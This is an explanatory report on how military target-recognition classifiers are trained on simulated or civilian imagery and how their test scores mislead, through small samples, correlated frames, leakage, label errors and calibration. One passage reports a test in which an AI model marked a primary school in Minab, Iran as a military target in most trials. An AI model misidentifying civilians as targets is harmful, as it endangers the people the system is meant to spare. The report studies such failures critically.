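MOCEM, which Scalian DS has developed for the French defence ministry for more than twenty years, searches the mesh for the shapes that usually dominate a radar image, such as flat plates and corners where two or three surfaces meet at right angles. It then calculates each shape's echo with a formula instead of tracing rays.

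Both simulators leave out some physics to save time. Salsa cannot yet compute diffraction, the bending of waves around edges, and Camus and colleagues switched off MOCEM's optional diffraction calculation. A real radar also sends hundreds or thousands of pulses as it flies past, and parts of the vehicle come into view or disappear during the flight, but both simulators compute the image from a single position in the middle of the pass.

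Programs that solve the wave equations more rigorously take far too long to produce the tens of thousands of images that training needs. *Fast Generation of Representative Synthetic Dataset with Salsa to Train ATR Models* reports that Salsa, which uses approximations, produced 21,600 images in about seven minutes on one gaming graphics card with one ray per square centimetre. With one ray per square millimetre it needed about seven hours, and networks trained on the finer images did no better on real radar images. With one ray per 1,000 square centimetres, the networks' accuracy fell from about 85 to 41.55 per cent because the rays missed most of the vehicle's shape.

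### Artefacts of the simulator

A network trained on simulated images can learn *artefacts*, which are features that come from the simulator and are absent from measured images. Suppose the 3D model of a T-62 has a square corner between turret and deck, where the real tank has a rounded one. Square corners return a strong radar echo in many directions, so nearly every simulated image of the T-62 has a bright point there. The network can reduce its training loss by using this point to identify the tank. Training on simulated images won't correct this rule, even though the point is absent from measured images of the T-62.

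This is especially likely when a developer uses one 3D model per vehicle type, because every peculiarity of the mesh then correlates perfectly with the label. Training on images of a single real T-72 creates the same problem, but a 3D model of a T-72 is also partly inaccurate.

Camus and colleagues used one model per vehicle type and tried to limit the effect of errors in those models with a training method called ADASCA. Each time an image is used in training, ADASCA randomly changes the resolution, the background, the noise and the vehicle's position. It also deletes some of the brightest points at random, so that a network cannot rely on any one of them. This should help against a false bright point, but it does not correct a hull that is ten centimetres too long in every image.

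One clear advantage of simulation over the measured benchmarks is that it can put all the vehicles on the same ground, or on randomly chosen ground, so the background carries no information about the vehicle.

### The SAMPLE dataset

Measuring the gap between simulated and real images requires pairs that differ only in how they were made. In 2019 the US Air Force Research Laboratory released such a collection, the Synthetic and Measured Paired and Labeled Experiment (SAMPLE), because of the cost of real data. *The Synthetic and Measured Paired and Labeled Experiment (SAMPLE) Dataset*, a US defence summary, says that collecting and labelling enough real radar images is prohibitively expensive and that simulation introduces assumptions developers must deal with.

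*IRASNet* (2024) reports that SAMPLE contains 1,345 image pairs. They cover ten vehicles, including the T-72, the BMP-2 and the American M1 and M60 tanks. In each pair, one image comes from the MSTAR measurements, and a simulator computed the other from a detailed 3D model of the same vehicle, using the same angles and 0.3-metre resolution.

The pairs still differ visibly. The simulated vehicles stand on a uniform rough surface, and *Soft Segmented Randomization* notes that this makes the speckle and the brightness of the ground noticeably different from those in the measured images. In *A deep learning approach*, Scarnati and Lewis (2019) reduced these differences before training by smoothing away speckle and transferring clutter between the images. The two kinds of image moved closer together on a map that places similar images near each other, and the treatment improved the performance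 of a network trained without any measured images.

Inkawhich, Inkawhich and colleagues (2021) trained networks only on SAMPLE's simulated images and tested them on the measured ones. Camus and colleagues put the networks' best accuracy at almost 95 per cent, but they also explain why simulation is probably not yet as close to replacing measurement as that figure suggests.

SAMPLE shows each vehicle only from directions between 10 and 80 degrees, so it lacks views from straight ahead, straight behind or directly from the side, which may be the hardest. Its simulated vehicles also match the measured ones unusually well because they are based on detailed information about the vehicles that the radar recorded, information that an army rarely has about an enemy's tank.

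The measured images have another flaw. *Robust SAR ATR on MSTAR with Deep Learning Models* (2022) points out that the makers of SAMPLE shifted each one until the vehicle lined up with the vehicle in the matching simulated image. Nobody can do this in the field, because choosing a simulated image of the same vehicle from the same angle requires already knowing what the vehicle is. When the French researchers made the test slightly less favourable, with changes that any real use would involve, accuracy fell by almost 30 points to 66 per cent.

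### Training on simulated images alone

In their own experiments, Camus and colleagues avoided tailoring the simulation to the test data. They took ten free 3D models from the internet, one for each MSTAR type, and gave them generic materials. Salsa and MOCEM each simulated images of the vehicles at every half degree of rotation and at depression angles of 16, 17 and 18 degrees, giving 21,600 images per simulator (10 × 720 × 3). They used the standard MSTAR test set, measured at 15 degrees. *Fast Generation* repeated the exercise with Salsa in 2026 and varied the ground under the vehicles.

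| Simulated training images | Accuracy on measured MSTAR images |
|---|---|
| MOCEM (2025) | 80.58% |
| Salsa (2025) | 86.35% |
| MOCEM and Salsa together (2025) | 87.91% |
| Salsa, no reflections between vehicle and ground (2026) | 77.93% |
| Salsa, flat ground (2026) | 79.43% |
| Salsa, one of nine kinds of rough ground (2026) | 82.34% to 86.42% |
| Salsa, all nine kinds of rough ground mixed (2026) | 87% |

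The two simulators received the same 3D models and materials, and the networks had the same training method, so the 5.77-point gap in the first two rows comes from how the simulators calculate echoes. A developer with only one simulator would need measured images to discover it.

Camus and colleagues combined the simulators, hoping that their errors would partly cancel, and accuracy rose by about 1.6 points. Part of that gain may come from greater variety in the training set, since mixing nine kinds of ground in Salsa alone raised accuracy to about the same level.

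The ground matters because radar waves also bounce between it and the vehicle, and these double reflections change the vehicle's own appearance. Without these reflections, networks scored about 8.5 points lower than with the best ground. The best ground was "moderately rough bare soil", which scored one point higher than "short grass", although the MSTAR vehicles stood on grass. With three networks per ground, a one-point difference is weak evidence that bare soil is better.

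Bare soil gave the highest score of any single ground, but a developer without measured images could not have known to choose it, because only the scores on those images showed that it worked best. The mixed training set matched that score without anyone having to know which ground was best, so its 87 per cent is the more useful result.

Networks trained on measured MSTAR images reach about 99 per cent. The grass explains little of the difference, since these networks score nearly as well without it. But their training images mostly show the same individual vehicles as the test images, while the French networks were not trained on any of those vehicles. The ten-point gap therefore includes the effect of ordinary differences between one T-72 and another, as well as faults in the simulation.

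Most of the errors are between similar vehicles. With both simulators combined, the networks recognised 99 per cent of the D7 bulldozers but only 76.1 per cent of the T-72s, and they mistook 20.4 per cent of the T-72s for T-62s. Overall accuracy rises to 92.14 per cent if a user only needs to know that the vehicle is a main battle tank, but the confusion could be serious if T-62s and T-72s belong to different armies.

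Outside confirmation would be welcome, because the French defence ministry paid for the work and Scalian DS develops both simulators. Camus and colleagues mention a blind trial with other vehicles and another radar, in which the team that made the simulated images and trained the networks never saw the test images. They say the results were similar but give no figures. If an independent group published such a trial in full, it would be stronger evidence than any score on MSTAR, because radar researchers have tuned their methods on that dataset for decades.

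*Fast Generation* concludes from Salsa's speed that producing and labelling training data is no longer a bottleneck. This is fair for a vehicle with a good 3D model. For a launcher known only from two blurred parade photographs, building the 3D model becomes the bottleneck, and a wrong guess about the launcher's shape is repeated in all 21,600 consistently labelled images.

### Game engines and image generators

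Developers can also make artificial images that resemble ordinary photographs. In *Synthetic Data for Target Acquisition*, Felter, Sustaita and Starling (2024) compared two methods at the US Military Academy. They collected 508 real training images, mostly drone pictures that seem to come from the war in Ukraine. To these they added either 1,254 frames from Unreal Engine, a video game engine, or 810 pictures from Stable Diffusion, which generates images from text. They used the YOLOv5 detector and tested it on 183 real images.

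Their measure was *average precision*, which rises from 0 to 1 as a detector finds more of the objects with fewer false alarms. Because false alarms lower the score, it is not the same as the share of vehicles found. A detection counts as correct if its box and the labelled box overlap on at least half the area the two cover together.

Mixing real and synthetic images gave scores of 0.700 and 0.719, with game-engine images scoring slightly higher. Training first on synthetic images and then on real ones gave 0.695 and 0.716. Felter and colleagues describe the gain over real images alone as roughly 10 per cent. Synthetic images alone did poorly. Training on real images first and synthetic ones afterwards brought no significant improvement, which makes sense because the last phase of training then lowers the loss only on game-engine tanks.

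The study is small and fairly old. The mixed training set was about three and a half times as large as the real one, and training used the same number of passes over each. The networks trained on the mixed set therefore took many more steps, which might explain some of the gain. A difference of 0.019 on 183 images is too small to show which kind of synthetic image is better.

The study by Felter and colleagues is still useful for showing how the synthetic pictures differed from real ones. Tanks in the game-engine scenes were nearly always clearly visible, because adding smoke, fog and rain took too much computing power and labour. The real pictures had smoke and poor image quality. Stable Diffusion often drew tanks without a main gun. Felter and colleagues removed the worst pictures but kept some with minor errors of this kind, because flawless ones were too hard to get. The tanks without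 guns are still labelled "tank", so the detector learns from these errors as well as from the accurate pictures.

Newer methods, such as those in the French radar studies, produce simulated images much faster and in much greater variety. None of these experiments tested whether a detector trained on simulated smoke or netting works with real smoke or netting.

### Civilian drone footage

VisDrone is an appealing substitute because its images are real. It contains 263 videos and 10,209 still images, with 2.5 million labels. The images were taken from heights and angles similar to those of a drone searching for a tank, and the objects in them are similarly small. In 2026, Liezenga and colleagues tested how much this similarity helps by running public detectors on the STORE footage before and after further training them on VisDrone.

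The table gives average precision for persons and vehicles together, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Detector | From the air, unchanged | From the air, after VisDrone | From the ground, unchanged | From the ground, after VisDrone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5 (large) | 15.4 | 18.5 | 22.6 | 13.1 |
| YOLO11 (extra large) | 13.3 | 18.8 | 26.7 | 10.6 |
| YOLO-World (extra large) | 15.8 | 19.2 | 28.3 | 14.6 |
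| D-FINE (medium) | 16.9 | 23.4 | 26.2 | 19.9 |
| RT-DETR (R50) | 17.5 | 27.1 | 26.9 | 18.9 |
| RT-DETR (R101) | 18.7 | 25.8 | 29.7 | 21.9 |

Extra training on VisDrone improved every detector on aerial images, with RT-DETR gaining the most. It also made every detector worse on ground-level images, and YOLO11 lost more than half of its score. This is probably because the loss function counted only errors on VisDrone during the extra training, so nothing kept the parameters close to values that worked at ground level. Developers could mix ground-level images back into the training set, as Felter and colleagues did with real and synthetic images, but this comparison did not test such a mixture.

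Even the best scores are below 30. Boxes that leave out the gun barrel probably explain little of this, because a box around only the hull of a T-72 still covers about 74 per cent of a label that includes the gun, which is enough to count as a correct detection.

Small objects are a bigger problem. Liezenga and colleagues call an object small if its box covers less than 32 by 32 pixels. Seen from directly above, a hull of 7 by 3.5 metres falls below this limit once each pixel covers more than about 15 centimetres of ground. To compare results by object size, they used a stricter score, which averages over several overlap requirements from 50 to 95 per cent. After training on VisDrone, the larger RT-DETR's score fell from 54.9 to 39.7 on large objects and from 25.0 to 19.8 on medium ones, and rose from 7.7 to 8.1 on small ones. With or without VisDrone, no detector reached 10 on small objects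 seen from the air, which is the view a reconnaissance drone has most of the time.

Trees or rain partly hide some of the vehicles in the STORE footage. The study doesn't report separate scores for these vehicles, so its results don't show how much of the difficulty comes from concealment.

The two viewpoints also differ in location, with all 654 aerial frames showing a military site at Fontevraud in France and all 2,662 ground frames showing a testing area near Kongsberg in Norway. The STORE recordings include both snow and milder, rainy weather. Comparing the air and ground columns therefore mixes the effect of viewpoint with that of place. The comparison with and without VisDrone is more reliable, because each detector was tested on the same frames both times.

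Liezenga and colleagues conclude that training on military images is still crucial. They are probably right, but their experiment shows only that public models and civilian images fall short. None of the detectors had trained on the STORE footage or anything like it, so the study does not measure how much such training would have improved them.

### Models trained on the web

A *web-scale model* learns from very large numbers of images and texts from the internet. The user then describes the task in words instead of collecting examples. YOLO-World, which works partly this way, connects image features with the meaning of words, so a user can type the name of an object that was never on a fixed class list.

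Part of the model's training data was CC3M-Lite, a set of 3.3 million captioned images. A program assembled it from billions of web pages, using descriptions that people had attached to their pictures for their own readers. On the web, "tank" can mean an armoured vehicle, a water tank or an aquarium, and photographs of armoured vehicles probably come more often from museums and parades than from a tree line in winter. The model's training labels therefore depend on how millions of strangers described their pictures, and nobody has checked more than a sample of those labels.

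The YOLO-World paper names its training datasets, but companies that offer large general models, such as Claude or GPT, generally do not publish a list of the images they trained on. A military user therefore cannot find out whether the data included satellite images of a certain region, who labelled them, or how old they were. The user also cannot rule out that the test images were in the training data, as the STORE partners could because their footage was private.

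*Mind the Gap* (2024) criticises the wider debate on military AI for neglecting a method that safety engineers have long used, which is to make a limited claim that could turn out false and then test the system against it. For example, a test could disprove the claim that a model distinguishes schools from barracks in images of southern Iran at a given resolution, but the claim that it "understands satellite images" is too vague to test this way.

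A recent experiment by Vals AI, a company that evaluates AI models, comes close to testing the second claim. In the experiment, reported in *Frontier models have few guardrails around autonomous weapons* (November 2026), models had to mark military objects in real satellite images of Minab, Iran, where a primary school stands beside a military complex. According to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Claude Marked an Iranian School as a Military Target*, the images dated from 2024 and 2025, and a wall had separated the school from the complex for years. An answer counted against a model if its box covered the school or its point fell inside the building's outline.

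NDTV's *AI Models Regularly Misidentify Civilians As Military Targets In Tests* reports that Claude Opus 5.5 marked the school in 22 of the 32 standard trials (69 per cent). OpenAI's models never marked it in those trials.

Thirty-two answers about this one site show how consistently a model makes a particular mistake there, but not whether it would make the same mistake about a school in another town. The 69 per cent figure is also not an accuracy rate for any system in military use. Vals AI says it did not specifically evaluate targeting accuracy or performance in real US military workflows, and NDTV adds that the researchers had no access to the versions that some companies adapt for governments.

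The mistake is easy to understand, because from above a school and a barracks both look like a long roof beside a yard. The information that distinguishes them is often outside the image, in a map or a register of schools. The neighbouring complex may also have influenced the answer, much as the grass influenced the networks trained on MSTAR, though the experiment did not test this.

OpenAI's clean result may come from news coverage of Minab rather than a better ability to recognise schools. Reports spread widely after a US strike hit the school in February 2026, and a model trained on them might avoid the building because it had learned about that particular place. Only the developers could check this. A fairer comparison would use many schools that have never been in the news, some next to military sites and some far from them.

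### Simulated images as test data

All the experiments above trained classifiers on substitutes and tested them on real images. A bad simulator does limited harm in this setup because testing on real images reveals its flaws. When Salsa left out ground reflections, the score on measured images fell to 77.93 per cent, so the researchers knew that something important was missing.

This check is lost if the test images are simulated too. If the simulated tank has a square corner that the real tank lacks, the corner will appear in both the training and test sets, and a network that relies on it will score well. Felter and colleagues kept synthetic images out of their test set because the result would otherwise describe performance only on synthetic images.

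*Fast Generation of Representative Synthetic Dataset with Salsa to Train ATR Models* allows an estimate of how much a test on simulated images can understate the error rate. The researchers simulated a counterpart to each of the 3,203 measured test images, at the same angles, on nine kinds of ground. They then made the simulated images harder to classify by adding small distortions calculated to mislead a network, in order to imitate the difference between simulation and reality. Networks trained on all nine grounds averaged 93.59 per cent accuracy on these images and about 87 per cent on the measured ones. Even with the distortions, the error rate on the simulated test was 6.4 per cent, about half the rate of about 13 per cent on the measured images.

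Simulated tests are still useful for comparisons that no real dataset permits. The MSTAR vehicles apparently all stood on the same field, so the measured images cannot be used to test performance on other ground. In simulation, the researchers could change only the ground. Networks trained on one kind of ground lost 3.67 points on average when the ground changed, while those trained on all nine kinds scored similarly on each.

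A developer can act on such a loss, because a network that fails on simulated gravel has a weakness worth investigating. A good score on simulated gravel is much weaker evidence that the network can handle real gravel, which may differ in some way the simulator leaves out.

When real images are very scarce, they are therefore more useful for testing than for training. Camus and colleagues take a similar view and would use measurements mainly to adjust the simulator and validate the trained networks. The same images should not be used for both. If a developer corrects the 3D model of a new launcher until it matches all 200 available photographs, the network will have learned from the test set through the simulator, and the developer will have no unused photographs with which to detect this.

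## What a test score measures

Suppose a developer keeps 200 photographs out of training and the classifier names 190 of them correctly. Its *accuracy*, the share of answers that are right, is 95 per cent. Using that figure to predict accuracy in the field assumes that the photographs are a random sample of the images the classifier will process there. Ellis, Wigness and Fiondella (2023), in *A Mapping of Assurance Techniques for Learning Enabled Autonomous Systems*, call test accuracy a naive measure because it depends on this assumption, which they consider especially doubtful in contested environments. Much can still go wrong even if the assumption holds.

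The developer wants to know $L_D$, the error rate over the whole population of images that the classifier could meet. The test gives $L_S$, the error rate on a sample of $n$ images:

$$L_D=\Pr\big[f(x)\neq y\big],\qquad L_S=\frac{\text{wrong answers in the test}}{n}$$

Another 200 photographs would give a slightly different $L_S$. A 95 per cent *confidence interval* expresses this uncertainty. It is a range calculated by a method that captures the true value in about 95 of every 100 samples. NIST, the American standards institute, describes a method that Edwin Wilson proposed in 1927. For a measured accuracy $\hat p$ and $z=1.96$, the limits are

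$$\frac{\hat p+\frac{z^2}{2n}\pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\frac{z^2}{n}}$$

For 190 correct answers out of 200, the 95 per cent confidence interval for accuracy runs from 91.0 to 97.3 per cent. The result is therefore consistent with a true error rate anywhere from 2.7 to 9.0 per cent.

### How many trials a claim needs

Claims about rare errors need much larger tests. Suppose an army requires an error rate below 1 in 1,000. If the true rate were exactly 1 in 1,000, the chance of seeing no errors in $n$ independent trials would be $0.999^n$, which falls to 5 per cent at 2,995 trials. A tester therefore needs about 3,000 error-free trials to show with 95 per cent confidence that the classifier meets the requirement.

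The general shortcut is the *rule of three*: if no errors occur in $n$ cases, the upper limit for the error rate is about $3/n$. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to evidence on the harms of medical treatments, recommends the rule for drug trials in which no patient suffered a given side effect. It also advises readers to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for harm, since researchers won't find side effects they don't check for.

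One error raises the requirement to about 4,700 trials, and two raise it to about 6,300. The tester has to fix the number of trials in advance, because someone who keeps adding trials until the results look good enough will sometimes pass a classifier that should fail.

### Frames from the same flight

The 3,000 trials must be independent, and video frames are not. If a drone passes a tank in deep shadow, the detector will probably miss it in most frames of that pass. Let $\rho$ be the correlation between the results of two frames from the same pass, with 0 meaning unrelated and 1 meaning always the same. For $n$ frames in passes of $m$ frames each, the number of independent frames that would give the same precision is

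$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

With 3,000 frames from 30 passes and a correlation of 0.5, the effective sample size is $3{,}000/(1+99\times0.5)$, or about 59. If the detector makes no mistakes on the 3,000 frames, the upper limit for its error rate is about 5 per cent, instead of the 0.1 per cent that 3,000 independent frames would give.

The same adjustment works for confidence intervals. *A note on Wilson coverage intervals for proportions estimated from complex samples* extends Wilson's method to such data by replacing $n$ with an adjusted sample size. For an accuracy of 95 per cent on 3,000 independent frames, the interval is 94.2 to 95.7 per cent. With an effective sample size of 59 frames, it widens to 86.2 to 98.3 per cent.

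Longer recordings hardly help, because 30 passes at a correlation of 0.5 can never be equivalent to more than 60 independent frames. The same total of 3,000 frames, split into 300 passes of ten, would be equivalent to about 545. The 0.5 is only an example, and testers can estimate the real correlation by comparing results within and between passes. If 0.5 applied to the STORE footage, the 3,316 frames from 80 videos would be equivalent to about 156 independent frames.

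Venkat and Anjali (2026), in *Aerial Person Detection under Edge Constraints*, address this problem in a study of drones that search for missing people. They draw whole locations at random, with repeats, and recalculate the result, doing this 2,000 times and taking the range that covers the middle 95 per cent of results. In one comparison, checking the detector's 16 best candidates per image with a second network raised the share of people found by 8.8 percentage points. The interval was wide, from 2.4 to 12.5 points, because the 3,091 people in the test came from only 15 locations. One location had 1,312 of them and accounted for about half the gain.

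The same shortage of locations affects thresholds. Venkat and Anjali set the threshold of YOLO11n, a small standard detector, to produce a chosen number of false alarms at one location. At the other locations, the same threshold produced 1.7 to 3.4 times as many. Even if all the locations belong to the same population, a threshold set at one of them is based on a sample of one.

A tester can also count encounters with an object instead of individual frames, which are correlated when they show the same object. *Zephyron* (2026), a design for a solar-assisted survey robot, proposes to measure how many predefined encounters the robot detects.

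### Precision when targets are rare

Accuracy counts missed targets and false alarms together, so testers use three other measures to separate them. The *detection rate*, or recall, is the share of targets that the system marks. The *false-alarm rate* is the share of other objects that it marks. *Precision* is the share of marked objects that are targets, which is the figure an operator needs when looking at a marked object.

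Precision depends on how common targets are. If $\pi$ is the share of objects that are targets, $d$ the detection rate and $f$ the false-alarm rate, then

$$\text{precision}=\frac{\pi d}{\pi d+(1-\pi)f}$$

The table applies this to 10,000 objects and a system with a 90 per cent detection rate and a 5 per cent false-alarm rate.

| | Half of the objects are targets | One object in 100 is a target |
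|---|---|---|
| Targets | 5,000 | 100 |
| Other objects | 5,000 | 9,900 |
| Targets marked | 4,500 | 90 |
| Other objects marked | 250 | 495 |
| Precision | 95% | 15% |
| Accuracy | 92.5% | 95.0% |

About five out of six marks in the second column are wrong, yet accuracy is higher than in the first. A program that marked nothing would be 99 per cent accurate there.

Restoring 95 per cent precision at the same detection rate would require a false-alarm rate of about 0.05 per cent, a hundred times lower. By the rule of three, a tester would need more than 6,000 independent non-targets without a false alarm to show that a classifier had reached this rate. The developer can instead accept more missed targets by raising the threshold or applying the log-odds correction for class frequencies.

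A test set with the same proportions as the field contains few targets, so it gives an imprecise estimate of the detection rate. If only 100 of 10,000 objects are targets and the classifier detects 90 of them, the confidence interval for the detection rate runs from 82.6 to 94.5 per cent. Testers therefore have good reason to add targets. This does not distort the detection rate or the false-alarm rate, as long as the added targets look like those in the field. But the precision measured on the enriched test set will be far too high, so testers need to calculate precision from the formula, using the field's proportion of targets.

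### Average precision

Results are harder to count for detectors, because they draw their own boxes. *Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP* (2025) follows the usual rules. A box is a false alarm if its class is wrong or it doesn't overlap a labelled box enough, and a labelled object without a matching box is a miss. Correct rejections have no natural count, because there are countless places in an image where the detector could have drawn a box.

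Testers therefore usually report the number of false alarms per frame, per hour or per square kilometre. In Venkat and Anjali's study, the detector with the second network produced 0.64 false alarms per frame, or about 77 per minute at two frames per second. An operator might see fewer separate alerts, because a single rock can cause a false alarm in many frames.

Average precision, the score in the VisDrone comparison, combines a detector's results at all thresholds. Suppose a test contains four tanks and the detector returns five boxes. In order of score, they are right, right, wrong, right and wrong. Precision is 1 when the first tank is found, 1 at the second and 3/4 at the third. The fourth tank is never found, so it contributes zero:

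$$\text{AP}=\tfrac14\left(1+1+\tfrac34+0\right)\approx0.69$$

*Mean average precision* (mAP) is the mean of this value over all classes.

mAP covers every threshold, so it does not describe how a system performs at the one threshold an operator uses. In *A Comparative Study of Modern Object Detectors for Robust Apple Detection* (2026), a version of RT-DETR, the detector family that did best on the STORE footage, reached 0.95 for the area under its precision-recall curve. At a threshold of 0.05 it found 97 per cent of the apples but produced 5,061 false alarms, so its precision was only 22 per cent. An operator could choose a higher threshold, but a buyer who knows only the mAP cannot tell how many false alarms to expect at any threshold.

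The overlap rule also penalises the same error more heavily on small objects. If a detector places a box of 100 by 100 pixels two pixels too far right and two too far down, the overlap is still 92 per cent. The same shift reduces the overlap of a 10-by-10 box to 47 per cent, below the usual limit of 50, so the detection counts as both a miss and a false alarm. Sightline Intelligence, which sells detection software for drones, warns about this effect in the trade publication Unmanned Systems Technology. The company also sells tracking, so it has a commercial interest in its other point, but it is correct that mAP evaluates single frames and leaves out any improvement from tracking an object over time.

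### Leakage between training and test sets

A test score overstates performance if the training set contains the test images or near copies of them, a problem called *leakage*. Drone video produces many near copies, and a random split puts some in the training set and others in the test set. The network can then classify a test image by recognising a street it memorised in training.

*E-Waste-Bench* (2026), a test collection for sorting discarded data-centre hardware, measures leakage as the share of test images with a near-duplicate in the training set. It reduces each image to a 64-bit fingerprint and groups images whose fingerprints differ from the group's central fingerprint by at most six bits. A random split has a leakage rate of 0.75, which falls to zero when each group is kept on one side of the split.

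How much leakage raises a score depends on the data. In *Beyond the Performance Illusion*, Patil, Jain and Krishnan (2026) trained a small YOLO detector on VisDrone, a set of civilian drone footage. When they split the images at random between training and validation, the detector scored 38.0 mAP on the validation images but 29.1 on a separate test set. When they kept similar images on the same side of the split, it scored 30.6 and 29.2. The detector was about equally good both times, but the random split made it look almost nine points better than it was. Patil and colleagues are promoting their own splitting method, but the separate test set is a fair check on it.

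Venkat and Anjali found a larger difference in HIT-UAV, a set of 2,898 thermal images taken from drones. They inferred 39 blocks of recording from the frame numbers, and every block had frames in both the published training and test sets. Their own small detector found 32.7 per cent of people on the published split and 12.3 per cent when they held out whole blocks. They call this comparison exploratory. The blocks are inferred, and they chose some settings using frames that they later held out, so leakage may not explain the whole difference. Test sets can also contain exact copies of training images. In one release of HERIDAL, a collection of mountain search images, 66 of the 103 test images are such copies.

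When there are few recordings, leakage can make a useless classifier look moderately good. *How Much Do RF Drone Benchmarks Overstate?* (2026) tested whether a program could tell two drone models apart by their radio signals, using four recordings of each. The program scored 0.74 on a scale from 0 to 1 when parts of each recording were in both the training and test data. When whole recordings were held out for testing, the score fell to 0.46, about the level of guessing.

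A small amount of data leakage may cause most of the inflation in a test score. *Improving Image Data Leakage Detection in Automotive Software* (2024) describes an experiment that added leaked images in steps to a clean split of driving data. Scores rose by more than 12 per cent in each of the first two steps, but never by more than 5 per cent in a step once the split was leaky.

Carefully built, widely used datasets have leaks too. *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favourite Dataset* (2024) reports that 797 ImageNet validation images are also in the training set, and that 68 per cent of the validation images for "planetarium" show the same building in Buenos Aires. According to *Data Leakage in Visual Datasets* (2025), most visual datasets have some leakage.

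Developers can prevent most leakage by putting all the images from a given flight or site in either the training set or the test set. If an army has removed the dates and places from its footage, developers can use Patil and colleagues' method to group frames by visual similarity instead. A random split is still reasonable for a fixed camera that will keep watching the gate where it recorded the training images, as long as nobody uses the score to predict performance at another gate.

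### Repeated use of one test set

Developers can also inflate a score by using the test results to decide which version to keep. Suppose fifty classifiers all have a true accuracy of 95 per cent, and a developer tests them on the same 200 photographs. If their errors are unrelated, the highest scorer will typically get about 196 right, or 98 per cent. Real versions of a classifier share many errors, so the gain from luck is usually smaller.

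By 2019, researchers had been comparing image networks on the ImageNet and CIFAR-10 photographs for almost ten years, and many suspected that the scores had become inflated. To check, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built new test sets for *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019). They followed the original procedures as closely as they could, taking photographs from the same sources and giving labellers the same instructions.

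Every network was less accurate on the new images, by 11 to 14 percentage points on ImageNet and 3 to 15 on CIFAR-10. The best ImageNet network dropped from 83 to 72 per cent. The new ImageNet set had 10,000 photographs, enough that chance in the choice of photographs could account for only about one point of the drop.

Recht and colleagues divided the difference between the old error rate $L_S$ and the new one $L_{S'}$ into three parts:

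$$L_S-L_{S'}=(L_S-L_D)+(L_D-L_{D'})+(L_{D'}-L_{S'})$$

The old photographs came from population $D$ and the new ones from population $D'$. The first bracket is the effect of tuning on the old test set, the second is the difference between the populations, and the third is random sampling error in the new set.

Newer networks lost less accuracy on the new tests than older ones did. If tuning were the main cause of the losses, newer networks should have lost more, because their developers had built on more years of results from the same test set. Each point gained on the old ImageNet test corresponded to about 1.1 points on the new one, and each point on CIFAR-10 to about 1.7. The ranking of the networks hardly changed. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new photographs were slightly harder, although they could not exclude a loss from tuning that affected all networks equally.

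Their choice of photographs had a surprisingly large effect on accuracy. When they used the photographs whose labels the most annotators had accepted, average accuracy was 2 points above the original score instead of 12 points below it. Both selections came from the same pool, and a manual review had removed wrongly labelled images.

A year later, *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) explained most of the drop. Recht and colleagues had matched new photographs to old ones by the share of annotators who accepted the label, with about ten annotators per photograph. With so few votes, some unclear photographs get a high share by luck. The new pool contained more unclear photographs than ImageNet did, so more of these ended up in the new test set. When Engstrom and colleagues asked 40 annotators about each photograph, the average share was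 85.2 per cent for the old set and 80.7 per cent for the new one. After they corrected for this bias, about 3.6 points of the average 11.7-point drop remained unexplained.

These networks date from 2018 or earlier, so the size of the drop is weak evidence about current ones. The two studies are still reassuring about tuning, at least for a test set with tens of thousands of images. Luck can affect the score much more on a military test set with a few hundred. The result about selection is less reassuring, because whoever builds a military test set also has to decide which drone frames are clear enough to include.

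### Errors in the reference labels

Testers count an answer as wrong when it differs from the label, but some labels are wrong. Corso, Karamadian and colleagues (2023), in *A Holistic Assessment of the Reliability of Machine Learning Systems*, cite estimates of 6 per cent wrong labels for ImageNet and 0.15 per cent for MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. If 6 per cent of the labels in a test set are wrong, a classifier that identifies every image correctly scores 94 per cent, while one that matches every label, including the wrong ones, scores 100 per cent.

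Even the lower rate of label errors, 0.15 per cent, would be too high for the test for a classifier error rate below 1 in 1,000. Four or five of the 3,000 labels would be wrong, so a perfect classifier would appear to make four or five errors and fail. Testers can recheck every label that the classifier disagrees with. This removes errors wrongly attributed to the classifier, but misses cases in which the classifier and the annotator made the same mistake.

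Targets that annotators overlooked also distort detectors' test scores. In the earlier netting example, the archive held 50 netted tanks, but annotators labelled only 15. Suppose a detector finds 12 of those 15 and 5 of the other 35. Its measured detection rate is 80 per cent, and the five unlabelled tanks count as false alarms. In fact, it found 17 of the 50 tanks, or 34 per cent, and raised no false alarms. The measured rate is too high because netting hides tanks from both annotators and detectors. Testers can avoid this error by placing the vehicles themselves and recording their positions, so that the labels do not depend on what anyone can see in the image.

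### Calibration

Operators can rely on the percentage beside a box only if the classifier is calibrated, so that its stated confidence matches the rate at which it is right:

$$\Pr\big[\text{answer correct}\mid\text{confidence}=c\big]=c$$

Of all the answers with 70 per cent confidence, for example, 70 per cent should be correct.

Testers check whether a classifier's confidence matches its accuracy by sorting its answers into groups by confidence. Suppose it gives 600 answers with 95 per cent confidence, of which 540 (90 per cent) are right, and 400 answers with 70 per cent confidence, of which 240 (60 per cent) are right. It is 5 points overconfident in the first group and 10 in the second. The *expected calibration error* is the average of these gaps, weighted by group size, which here is $0.6\times5+0.4\times10=7$ points.

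Like Holland Michel, Sightline Intelligence warns against reading confidence scores as probabilities of being right, but developers can often bring the scores closer to those probabilities. One common method is to divide all the raw scores by the same number, which developers choose using validation images. Dividing the earlier scores of 2, 1 and −1 by two reduces the confidence in "T-72" from 70.5 to 54.7 per cent. The order of the classes stays the same, so accuracy doesn't change.

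A classifier can be accurate but badly calibrated, or the reverse. Corso and colleagues compared more than 500 models on five aspects of reliability, including accuracy on familiar data and calibration, and found the five largely independent. A buyer who knows only a model's accuracy cannot assume that its confidence percentages are reliable.

Good calibration on average can also conceal large errors for some kinds of image. Suppose a classifier assigns 90 per cent confidence to each identification in a group of tanks, three quarters of them in the open and the rest under netting. If it correctly identifies all the open tanks and 60 per cent of the netted ones, its confidence matches its overall accuracy of 90 per cent. But the confidence shown to an operator for each netted tank is 30 percentage points too high. The error can be much larger on unfamiliar images, as it was with an experimental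 US Air Force classifier.

### Missed targets and marked civilians

Suppose two classifiers each examine 100 military and 900 civilian objects. The first misses 40 military objects and marks 10 civilian ones as targets. The second misses 10 military objects and marks 40 civilian ones. Both make 50 errors, so both are 95 per cent accurate.

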